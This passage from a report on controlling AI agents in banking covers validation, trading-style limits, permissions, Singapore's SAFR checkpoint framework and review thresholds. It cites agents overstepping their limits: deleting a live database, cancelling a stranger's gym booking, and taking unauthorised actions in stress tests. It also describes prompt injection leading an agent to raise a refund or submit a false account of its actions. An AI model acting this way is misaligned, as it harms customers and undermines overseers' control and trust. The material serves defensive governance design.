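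Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. Suppose that in the same 1,000 disputes the agent never sends money to the wrong customer. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Here that is 0.3%, or up to 30 misdirected payments a month at 10,000 disputes a month. To bring that figure below one a month, a bank would have to test about 30,000 disputes without a failure. It would do better to have the payment software block refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase.

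Old files are also harder to use for testing an agent than for testing a credit model. A credit model's output can't change the incomes recorded for past borrowers. But an agent reviewing an old dispute might ask the shop for proof of delivery when the original clerk didn't, so the file contains no reply. Validators then have to invent a reply or simulate the shop, and the test is only as realistic as that reply or simulation.

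An agent can also act improperly while reaching the correct outcome. The refund agent, for example, might make the right decision after searching the records of customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. The Financial Stability Board calls the assessment of agents an active area of research, partly because a firm must judge whether the agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it achieved its goal. The Board also notes that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a language model's output, and that some tasks have no verified right answer to compare the output with.

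JPMorgan Chase argues that checks made during design may not be enough, because an agent's behaviour may take shape only while it is running. It recommends evaluating the whole workflow, including the agent's tools, memory and connections to other systems, and continuing to evaluate it during use. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, likewise considers approval before deployment insufficient for systems whose effective capabilities may change afterwards.

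Many banks also can't examine the model they are supposed to validate. The Institute of International Finance's *Response to Consultation* cites the trade body's 2025 survey, in which 58% of firms required the same level of validation for bought-in models as for their own. In its 2026 survey, still unpublished at the time of the response, more than half of firms could not carry out equal validation. Most reported limited access to the supplier's training data, engineering details and information about updates, and trouble testing performance independently.

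Banks have an interest in persuading regulators that the old standards don't fit, since lighter standards would cost them less. The Bank Policy Institute, writing with the Institute of International Bankers, cites its own earlier view that SR 11-7 relied on traditional validation techniques that were "ill-suited" to agents. The difficulty is still real, and the Financial Stability Board, which has no such interest, describes much of it too. It is a reason to test agents differently, with simulated cases and repeated tests after each change, but not to test them less.

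### Trading algorithms

Unlike an employee or a statistical model, a trading algorithm acts directly on a live system, and does so too fast for a person to approve each step. Regulators therefore require firms to place software between the algorithm and the market. This software rejects any order that breaks a limit, regardless of how the algorithm generated it. Such controls work even when nobody fully understands the algorithm, which is much of their appeal for supervising agents.

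In the United States, the main text is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. In the European Union, the main text is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, which applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading. Both are law rather than guidance, but their requirements differ.

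| Control | Rule 15c3-5 (United States) | RTS 6 (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order goes out | Reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or price or size limits, and orders that look like duplicates | Block or cancel orders outside set price ranges or above a maximum value or volume, and cap the number of messages |
| Testing | No express duty to test an algorithm before use, but the broker must review its controls at least once a year | Test before first use and before any substantial update, separately from live trading, with a yearly validation and stress test |
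| Alerts | Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately after execution | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Stopping | Does not mention a kill switch by name | The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately |
| Responsibility | The chief executive certifies the controls each year | A person chosen by senior management authorises each deployment or substantial update |

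Two further details are useful for agents. Under the American rule, a broker must generally keep the controls under its own direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't raise its own limit. RTS 6 requires a throttle that switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The rules would already cover some AI agents. Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders sent through a broker's market access, whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent produced them. RTS 6 would apply to an investment firm whose agent decided the price, timing or size of orders with little human involvement. Neither rule covers payment card refunds, so a bank that applied their methods to refunds would be doing so voluntarily.

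#### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in a morning

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012. The SEC described what happened in an October 2013 settlement order.

Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until the order was filled. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran this program, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

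Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. When Power Peg ran again in 2012, it kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares.

From about 8 a.m., before the market opened at 9.30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the program and an error, "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

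Over the next 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the program sent more than four million orders into the market, or about 1,500 a second. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the program, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

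The SEC found several controls missing:

- Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the program with the customer orders entering it, although such a check would have had to notice the difference between 212 and several million.
- The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order.
- Its main tool for monitoring positions depended on people watching a screen, and sent no automatic alert about the firm's exposure.
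- No written procedure required a second technician to check the installation, and none told staff how to respond to a serious technical failure.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The company had a limit that couldn't stop anything, warnings that reached nobody who would act on them, and people who tried to help but had no plan. A bank could easily make the same mistakes with an AI agent by writing a spending limit into the agent's prompt, sending its error messages to an unread mailbox and leaving staff to work out how to shut it down.

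#### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

Software can check the price and size of a share order in a fraction of a second, and it can check some of the refund agent's actions in the same way. The bank could limit each dispute to one refund, no larger than the disputed payment. It could also compare refunds going out with disputes coming in, as Knight failed to do with its orders, and cap the daily total. If the agent settles 330 disputes a day and refunds £60 in each, it pays out about £20,000, so a cap of £30,000 would leave room for busy days and still stop a runaway agent within hours.

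No such cap would catch a wrong refusal, because a refusal moves no money. If the agent wrongly refused every claim, the bank could detect it with an alarm for a daily total of zero. But ten wrong refusals a day would lower the total by only £600, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary quiet day. A £60 refund to a dishonest customer would also stay within every limit.

Markets also make control easier because orders follow standard formats, so a broker can route them all through the same checks. A refund agent writes to shops, changes case files and explains decisions to customers, and these actions may pass through different systems. A limit on payments would not stop the agent from sending a customer a letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal.

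Stopping an agent is also more complicated than stopping a trading algorithm. The kill function in RTS 6 cancels unfilled orders, but an agent halted mid-dispute may already have promised a refund that it hasn't paid. JPMorgan Chase suggests that agents should be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand the work to a person, and that firms should consider what happens when an agent can't safely finish. The Financial Stability Board describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown, as in algorithmic trading, to a gradual return to human operation.

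### Which features carry over to agents

A bank should assign authority and responsibility for an agent as it does for an employee. The refund agent needs a named owner, its own login and a written limit on what it may decide. The owner has to be a person who can change or stop the agent, because nobody can discipline the agent. The bank shouldn't assume, as it might with an employee, that the agent will ask for help when a case looks odd. It has to set the conditions that trigger an approval request, and CNA reports that the Financial Stability Board's final text calls for clear triggers based on risk.

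As with a statistical model, someone independent should measure an agent's error rate. Approval should cover a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and task, and should lapse when any of them changes significantly, because the bank would otherwise be relying on tests of a system it no longer runs.

The trading rules add limits that the agent can't change, alerts that go to someone with a duty to act, and a stop procedure that staff have practised. The throttle on repeated execution needs almost no change to work for agents. The bank could suspend the refund agent after an unusual number of refunds in an hour, until its owner turns it back on. Some banks seem to be moving in this direction. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers list an agent's speed and use of computing resources among the measures that can trigger human intervention.

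A bank can extend this approach beyond numbers by turning parts of a judgement into yes-or-no conditions. Software can check that a refund goes back to the card that made the purchase, or that the shop's deadline for sending proof has passed. It can't so easily check whether a blurred photograph of a parcel on a doorstep proves that the customer received the shoes. The bank can measure how often the agent gets such cases wrong, but to catch an individual mistake before it reaches the customer, it needs a check that can assess the photograph, which an order limit can't do.

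## How far can restricted permissions contain an agent's mistakes?

Restricted permissions can strictly limit how much money an agent loses before someone stops it. They are much less effective against individual mistakes, because a wrong refund can pass the same software checks as a right one.

### Identity, access and lists

An agent needs its own login before a bank can set limits for it. If the refund agent shared a login with the clerks, the payment system couldn't hold the agent to a lower limit than theirs, and nobody could tell which of them had posted a credit. Cancelling the login to stop the agent would also lock out the clerks.

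Singapore's digital industry agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for firms of all kinds. The framework recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and making a person, department or supervising agent accountable for it. It also recommends that the firm issue these identities from one central system, so that it can find agents it no longer needs and remove their access.

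IMDA acknowledges that current login systems don't handle agents well. Most are built for one person with a fixed set of permissions, whereas an agent may serve several users with different permissions, or start other agents to do part of its work. If the refund agent starts a helper to read courier records, the helper shouldn't inherit the power to post credits. IMDA therefore recommends that an agent's authority expire with the task or session and that the agent be unable to pass it on.

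Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The refund agent, for example, doesn't need to close accounts or change addresses. The bank can go further and limit the agent to the records of the dispute it is handling, so it can't read unrelated customers' files.

Two companies described in IMDA's framework limit what their agents can do. Dayos, a software company, lets an agent reset passwords but keeps it out of security changes and releases of new software to live systems, which together make up about a tenth of its IT requests. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents that come with a supplier's product to that product, because the supplier may not have tested them in other systems.

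A firm can restrict tools and payees by listing either what it forbids or what it permits. A list of permitted items is safer because the software refuses anything the firm didn't think of. But a list of tools does little to restrict an agent that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard, since it can do almost anything a person at the same computer could. A bank gets more protection from a narrow tool built for the job. A refund tool, for example, could accept only a dispute number and an amount, and always pay the card used for the purchase, so the agent couldn't send the money elsewhere.

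An agent that pays suppliers needs a longer list of payees, and the list protects the firm only if the agent can't add to it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns about agents that can create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment. Even if the agent can't change the list, a payee on it may be wrong for a particular transaction. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out that software can check whether a payee is on the list, but deciding whether that payee is appropriate takes judgement.

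### Caps, and separating the proposal from the payment

Caps on the size, speed and total value of payments protect against different faults. A cap on each refund stops a misplaced decimal point from turning £60 into £6,000. An hourly cap slows an agent that is stuck in a loop, and a cap on the total limits the damage from many small payments.

Where the firm puts the caps also matters. For agents that pay from digital wallets, Gong recommends placing spending caps, approved payees and time windows as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still hold if the software running the agent misbehaves. For the refund agent, that means putting these limits in the payment system. Gong's design argument doesn't rest on an experiment, but it follows the same logic as the trading rules, which require brokers to check orders outside the algorithm.

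A bank can also bar the agent from making payments. The agent then submits a proposal with the dispute number, the amount and the reason, and a separate payment service checks it and moves the money. This adapts an old accounting rule, the segregation of duties, under which no single employee can request, approve and make a payment.

According to PYMNTS, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. Suppose a clerk approves a £60 refund, but the agent then follows an instruction planted in a shop's email and requests £600. The payment service refuses because it has no approval for £600. If the clerk had approved only "the refund for this dispute", the £600 payment might have gone through.

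Bank of Singapore, a private bank, limits its agents to making proposals. According to IMDA, the agents extract figures from tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff validate the result.

This separation helps only if the payment service checks something that the agent doesn't control. If the service pays any correctly formatted request, the agent can effectively make payments itself.

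### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker than a software check

The bank can enforce a £500 refund limit with a check in the payment system that rejects any higher amount. No wording in an email can change the result, because the check doesn't process the email. The bank could instead write "never refund more than £500" in the agent's prompt. This takes almost no effort, and the agent will usually comply, but prompt injection or a persuasive customer can lead it to break the rule.

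IMDA therefore prefers limits that give the same result every time. It recommends using access controls to block an agent from calling a forbidden tool, rather than a prompt telling the agent not to use it. When a firm must rely on a less dependable limit, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

Missing software restrictions let Replit's agent delete a live database, and they also led to a smaller incident at a Melbourne gym. According to SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't undo the cancellation. The gym presumably never meant to let members cancel each other's bookings, but its software allowed it.

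SC Media also cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions over 122 runs. These were stress tests, so the rate is a poor guide to routine work, but a bank shouldn't assume that an agent will stay within its scope just because it was told what the scope is.

Prompt instructions still reduce the number of proposals that the payment service has to reject, and they cover things that software can't easily check, such as the tone of a letter. Software checks can also fail, as Knight Capital found with an account limit that couldn't block an order. IMDA suggests testing the restrictions by trying forbidden actions before an agent goes live.

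### Singapore's SAFR framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with financial firms to combine these limits in one design. They published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means the time when the agent is working, not when the firm is building or testing it.

SAFR is an industry white paper that firms don't have to follow. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, names HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa among the eight industry members that helped write it. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring traffic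 between programs and could gain business if firms adopt SAFR.

SAFR addresses a gap in existing controls, which Boksic summarises as checks on models before deployment and audits after the fact, with nothing at the moment of action. People can't review every action, because agents act too often and too fast. Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, a software vendor's page, quotes SAFR's description of such review as "operationally impossible". SAFR instead places an automatic checkpoint between each decision and its execution.

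Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the parts of the checkpoint. Applied to the £60 refund for the missing shoes, they would work as follows:

1. The bank sets the agent's authority in advance. It writes a mandate that software can read, such as "refunds of up to £500 on disputed card payments". It keeps this with its other rules in a controls repository, which draws on company policy, regulation, product terms and users' instructions.
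2. The agent declares what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence, in a structured record called the governance envelope. Here the action is a £60 credit, the reason is that the shop sent no proof of delivery, and the evidence is the courier's record and the unanswered message to the shop.
3. Software checks the agent's identity against a register before it evaluates anything else.
4. A disposition engine compares the proposed action with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring.
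5. An audit log records the decision. The software can add entries to the log but can't change old ones without leaving signs of tampering.

Boksic lists five factors that help determine how a bank handles an agent's action: whether the bank can reverse it, how much money is at stake, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. A £60 refund to a long-standing customer might go through automatically, while a £450 refund on a week-old account might go to a clerk. Each bank sets its own thresholds.

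SAFR also changes how a case reaches the clerk. The SAFR paper criticises the usual method, an email or a dashboard flag, because it sets no deadline and leaves no audit record. Under SAFR, the clerk would receive the case in a standard format, with the agent's reason and evidence attached.

The log records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the basis for it, and the time taken at each stage. If the customer later complains, the bank can use it to check whether the agent broke a rule or the rule itself was wrong.

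#### Weak points in the design

According to Boksic, ordinary controls such as spending limits give a definite answer, but controls specific to AI, such as a check on the quality of the evidence, often give only a probability. The engine can reliably reject a £600 refund when the limit is £500, but it may be no better than the agent at judging whether a courier's photograph shows the right doorstep.

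The envelope is also partly the agent's own account of what it did. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that an attacker's planted instructions could lead an agent to submit a false but internally consistent account. The remedy is to compare the envelope with records that the agent didn't write. Treblle sells one way of doing this, but the bank could also check the courier's system directly for a delivery record for the parcel.

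The trade publication Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to connect an agent to SAFR. Either the agent produces a governance record before each action, or a gateway intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. Because the gateway works from the actual request, it would block an agent that declares a £60 refund but requests £600. It still can't confirm that the agent's reason for the request was true.

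Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) relays MAS's report that members have applied the framework to payments and treasury work, wealth management and client engagement. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with its subsidiary Bank of Singapore. A bank that adds a checkpoint to a workflow would still have to measure, on its own cases, how many wrong actions the checkpoint stops and how many right ones it delays.

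### The refund agent's worst case

Caps let a bank calculate the most it can lose without knowing anything about how the agent fails. Suppose the payment system allows at most £500 per refund and 40 refunds an hour, and the bank takes three hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. Even if every refund is wrong and as large as possible, the loss can't exceed

£500 × 40 × 3 = £60,000

A cap of £20,000 on the total paid out in a day lowers this to £20,000. In general, if c is the cap per refund, r the number of refunds allowed per hour, t the hours until the bank stops the agent, and D the most it can pay out in any 24 hours, then for a fault that lasts no more than a day

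maximum loss = the smaller of c × r × t and D

How well these limits contain a fault depends on how the software counts. If the daily total resets at midnight and the fault runs from 10.30 p.m. to 1.30 a.m., the agent can pay out £20,000 before midnight and another £20,000 after it. If the hourly count resets on the hour, a three-hour fault can span four clock hours, which would allow 160 refunds instead of 120. The software should therefore count over the previous 60 minutes and the previous 24 hours.

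| Limits and circumstances | Most the bank can lose |
|---|---|
| £500 per refund, 40 an hour, stopped after three hours | £60,000 |
| The same, with £20,000 in any 24 hours | £20,000 |
| The same, but the total resets at midnight during the fault | £40,000 |
| £20,000 in any 24 hours, but five copies of the agent each have their own total | £100,000 |
| £20,000 in any 24 hours, but nobody stops the agent for a week | £140,000 |

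Several other things must be true for the calculation to hold:

- Every payment the agent can make has to pass through the check. If the agent can also issue goodwill vouchers through another system, the bank has to limit those separately.
- The agent must be unable to change the caps, reset the counters or obtain a second login.
- If the checking software breaks down, payments have to stop. A system that lets refunds through unchecked during a fault has no ceiling when it most needs one.
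- The stop has to work, and it has to catch refunds that are already in the queue. The £60,000 figure depends on this, whereas the £20,000 figure holds for the first 24 hours even if nobody notices the fault.

The first condition is probably the hardest to meet in a large bank with many old systems. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), who work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, explicitly assume that it holds for the control system they propose for financial agents. They accept that a bank should narrow or reject their design if important actions bypass the checks.

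A low ceiling can also block legitimate refunds. The agent's ordinary refunds come to about £20,000 a day, so a £20,000 total would block some on any busy day. The £30,000 total suggested earlier leaves more room but raises the worst case by £10,000. The bank could instead tighten the other limits. Most of the £60,000 comes from the gap between a typical £60 refund and the £500 cap. If the software allowed only one refund per dispute, no larger than the disputed payment, 120 typical disputes would expose the bank to £7,200. A dishonest group could still file many £500 claims, so the bank would need the overall caps as well.

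The calculation covers only refund payments. It leaves out staff time, compensation, and any failure that involves no payment.

### What permission checks miss

#### A permitted action for the wrong reason

The refund agent is allowed to refund £60 for undelivered shoes. If it misreads the tracking record and issues the refund by mistake, its permissions won't block the payment, because the amount and card are correct and no rule is broken. Gong makes the same point about smart contracts, which are programs that make payments automatically when set conditions are met. They can enforce a spending limit, but they can't detect whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent into spending the money.

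Such errors can cost more than a runaway agent. At a 1% error rate, the refund agent gets 100 disputes a month wrong. If each error were a wrongful £60 refund, the bank would lose £6,000 a month, or £72,000 a year, without any single refund looking unusual. That is more than three times the £20,000 ceiling on losses from a one-day fault. Tighter caps would barely reduce this loss because the payments are already small.

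#### Harm from several permitted steps

Suppose the bank lets the refund agent update a customer's card details, because people lose cards, and also lets it send refunds to the card on file. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send money to any card. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues include this among six ways that controls that work separately can fail in combination. The steps may also be split between different agents, for example if one can edit a case file and another makes payments based on its contents.

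One reply is to apply rules to whole sequences of actions. An ordinary permission check considers only who is acting and what they want to do. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point to work by Kaptein and colleagues (2026), who make the answer depend on four things:

permitted = f(agent, steps taken so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

The bank could then forbid any refund to a card that the agent changed earlier in the same case, while still allowing each action on its own. This rule applies whenever the card change comes before the refund, whatever happens in between, so nobody has to list the millions of sequences of actions an agent might take.

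Sequence rules need a reliable history that covers every agent and every day involved. Someone also has to think of the dangerous combination in advance. For part of this work, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping where untrusted data can travel through a system. If the map showed that text from a shop's email could reach the tool that changes card details, the bank would know to block that route. It is often simpler to take away one of the two permissions and let a clerk handle lost cards.

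#### Harm that isn't monetary

Besides wrong refusals, an agent can do other harm without moving money. It might tell a shop more about a customer than the shop needs to know. No spending cap would have stopped the Melbourne agent from cancelling a man's place in a gym class.

Permissions can still prevent some of this harm. The bank could keep the customer's address out of messages to shops, or require the agent to use approved letters. But the agent could pick the wrong letter, and even a well-worded refusal may be a mistake. SAFR's factors include the effect on the customer as well as the sum involved, so a bank could send every refusal to a person for review, or only those to customers who appear vulnerable. The second option would depend on how well the bank's software recognises such customers.

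#### Unfair patterns across many agents

A group of agents can treat people unfairly even when each agent passes its own checks. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues showed this by simulating 200 lending programs, which were simple decision rules rather than language models. The programs assessed two equally creditworthy groups of applicants, but one group had "thin files" (short credit histories), so the programs estimated its creditworthiness less precisely.

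Each program marked applicants down for uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

The uncertainty was 0.30 for applicants with full files and 0.65 for those with thin files. Caution started at about 0.3. At that level, if two applicants had the same estimate of 0.50, the one with a full file would score 0.41 and the one with a thin file 0.305. A lender with a threshold of 0.35 would accept only the first. If caution rose to 0.6, the scores would fall to 0.32 and 0.11, doubling the gap between them.

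The check tested whether each program treated applicants with the same score alike, and every program passed every time. Over 400 steps, however, the programs became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses on their loans. The difference in approval rates between the two groups of applicants grew from 5 percentage points, the limit the researchers had set, to 41, averaged over 20 runs.

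A monitor was then added to track approval rates across the whole population. When the difference exceeded the limit, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs and corrected the rest in proportion to the excess. This held the difference at 5.2 points.

The simulation shows that individual checks can miss a group-wide problem, but it doesn't show how often that would happen at a bank. The researchers built the steady rise in caution into the model, and they say the size of the effect won't carry over to real lending. Their monitor also had the exact difference in approval rates and could act on it immediately, advantages a bank would lack. The researchers didn't count the cost to the business.

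A bank with several refund agents could copy this idea by comparing refusal rates between groups of customers. If the agents demanded a delivery photograph for every claim, for example, people in blocks of flats might be refused more often because couriers leave their parcels in a shared lobby. Limits on individual refunds would not reveal this. The bank would find it only if it recorded the type of address and somebody thought to compare the results.

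## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

An action should wait for approval if a review would, on average, prevent more loss than it costs, if the law requires a person to decide, or if the possible harm is serious enough that a person should. For most routine refunds, a review would cost more than it saves, so a bank needs a way to pick out the few worth checking.

### Four levels of authority

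Han's four levels of authority apply to trading and anti-money-laundering work as well as to lending:

| Work | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price the loan |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute trades and adapt |
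| Anti-money-laundering | Retrieve evidence | Recommend what to do with an alert | Close or escalate the alert | Monitor and act |

The bank needs to keep more evidence as the agent gains authority. Suppose an agent helps review money-laundering alerts. If it only retrieves evidence, an investigator makes the decision and can explain it later, so a list of the records supplied may be enough. If the agent recommends closing an alert as harmless, the bank should also keep the recommendation and the investigator's reasons for accepting it. Once the agent closes alerts by itself, no investigator can explain the decision, so the bank must be able to explain it from its records.

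Han says those records must let the bank explain a decision by linking it to the facts and rules that produced it. They must also let the bank reconstruct the decision, which requires the original data, the version of the policy in force and the exact responses from other systems. Han calls any shortfall between the evidence required and the evidence kept the "verifiability gap", and argues that a firm can defend an agent's autonomy only if it keeps enough evidence. By this argument, even a very accurate trading agent shouldn't place orders alone if the firm can't later show why it placed them. Adding an approver may not solve the problem, because Han considers approval "performative" when nobody can follow the agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision.

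### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, L the loss that nobody can reverse afterwards, and c the cost of the review, including any delay. On average, a review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

The refund agent has an error rate of 1%, its reviewers catch 70% of errors, and each review costs £4. The break-even loss is therefore

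L = £4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.70) ≈ £571

This equals the £571 cost of catching one error when staff review everything, since spending that much to prevent a smaller loss makes no sense. The payment system caps refunds at £500, so if every dispute carried the same 1% risk, the bank would have no financial reason to review any refund.

Disputes carry different risks, though. The rule can be turned around to show how likely an error must be before a review pays:

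| Loss that can't be reversed | Chance of error above which a review pays |
|---|---|
| £60 | 9.5% |
| £200 | 2.9% |
| £500 | 1.1% |
| £5,000 | 0.11% |

If an agent always mishandles partial refunds, reviewing them saves money whenever an error would lose more than about £6. A good trigger finds groups of cases like this. Suppose the bank's triggers select 500 of the month's 10,000 disputes, and those 500 contain 40 of the 100 errors. Reviewing them costs £2,000 and catches 28 errors, at about £71 each, compared with £571 each when every dispute is reviewed. The other 72 errors still get through.

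The loss, L, is often smaller than the payment. If the bank can usually recover 80% of a wrongful £500 refund by reversing the credit, the loss is only £100, and a review is worth its cost only if the chance of error is above 5.7%. Delay makes each review more expensive, so it takes a larger loss to justify one. If holding a refund overnight costs the bank another £2 in customer calls, the break-even loss rises from £571 to £857. For a trading agent, the delay may cost far more than the reviewer's time, because the price can move while the order waits.

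*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for when an agent should ask for help. Assuming the person is always right, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being correct falls below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

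*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for mistakes by the person who takes over the case. When the agent has finished its work and only has to decide whether to hand over the case, the threshold becomes q − c/L, where q is the person's chance of being right. With a £60 loss (L), a £4 review (c) and a clerk who is right 98% of the time (q), the agent should hand over any case in which its own chance of being right is below about 91%. If the agent is more reliable than the clerk on a certain kind of case, handing it over costs more and makes the result worse.

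### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also introduce mistakes. If staff review all 10,000 disputes and wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they would create 99 errors, more than the 70 they remove. The catch rate may also fall as the number of reviews grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as cases pile up, so the best threshold for sending cases to a person depends on how many cases that threshold sends. If the refund clerks' catch rate halved to 35%, the break-even loss would double to £1,143.

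The law may require human involvement regardless of the cost. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) reports that the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy calls for human participation or oversight whenever AI is used to approve credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals or transfers. "Oversight" may let someone monitor the system without approving each case, but a bank subject to the policy can't go without human involvement just because the sums are small.

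The rule also gives the wrong answer on refusals if the bank counts only its own losses. When the agent wrongly refuses a £60 claim, the bank keeps £60, so a review would appear to have no value. The bank therefore has to include the customer's loss in L, and some losses are hard to price. A customer who is short of money may miss a rent payment without the refund, and correcting the mistake later and apologising won't undo that. Whether to send refusals to a person when the customer appears vulnerable is a judgement about fairness, which estimates of p and d can't settle.

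When a single error could cause a very large loss, it is hard to show that an agent is safe enough to act without review. Suppose an agent in the bank's treasury sends £10 million payments that the bank couldn't recover. If a review still costs £4 and catches 70% of errors, it is worth its cost when the chance of error is above about one in 1.75 million. To show with reasonable confidence that the agent's error rate was lower than that, the bank would need more than five million test payments without an error. Average losses are also a poor guide when one loss could make the bank fail, because a failed bank can't make up the loss on later payments. For such payments, requiring approval every time is simpler and safer than estimating the error rate.

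Finally, the rule treats every error as separate. If the agent misunderstands partial refunds, reviewing one such dispute could reveal the fault and prevent hundreds of further errors, so the review may be worth far more than the £60 at stake. This is a reason to review a few disputes of every kind, including kinds that no trigger selects.

Errors can also spread when later actions depend on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a share a of actions that nobody reviews, an expected harm h from each of them, and a number β for how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is then

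(1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is to review every action when h is greater than c, and none otherwise. If errors do spread and h is below c, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h) ÷ 2βh, as long as this is less than 1. In one worked example, the harm is a third of the cost of a review, so the firm would review nothing if errors didn't spread. Because they do, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The inputs are invented, and a bank would find β hard to measure, but the result is a good argument against leaving the early steps of a long task entirely unchecked.

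### Comparing the triggers

A trigger has to work from something that software can observe before the action takes effect. The main ones would look like this for the refund agent, with illustrative thresholds:

| Trigger | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A refund above £300 | Small wrong refunds, and wrong refusals |
| Irreversibility | A refund to an account that is about to close | Reversible mistakes that nobody notices in time |
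| New counterparty | The first dispute involving a particular shop | Mistakes and fraud involving familiar shops and customers |
| Departure from the assigned task | The agent tries to open the records of an unrelated customer | Wrong decisions that follow the usual steps |
| Stated confidence | The agent puts its chance of being right below 90% | Mistakes that the agent rates as near-certain successes |

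The amount of a refund is the simplest trigger to apply, but also one of the easiest to avoid. A dishonest customer could split a £600 claim into three claims of £200, so the software should add up each customer's refunds over several weeks. Irreversibility corresponds most directly to L in the break-even rule, but somebody has to classify the actions in advance, and whether an action can be reversed may depend on timing. For example, the bank can easily reverse a credit that the customer hasn't spent yet.

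The new-counterparty trigger is useful because the bank has no history with a new shop from which to estimate the risk. It fires most often in the agent's first weeks, when almost every shop is new. The agent must not be able to mark a shop as familiar by itself.

To detect when an agent departs from its task, the bank first has to define the task in a form that software can read. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a specification that lists an application's agents, tools, data sources, human checkpoints and permitted behaviour. Software outside the agents then checks their requests to tools, data sources and each other, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agents themselves. The paper's prototype implements some of these mechanisms. The hard part for a bank is deciding how much deviation to allow. If the refund agent needed approval for every change of plan,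 such as writing to a shop about a mismatched tracking number, it would have little advantage over an ordinary program.

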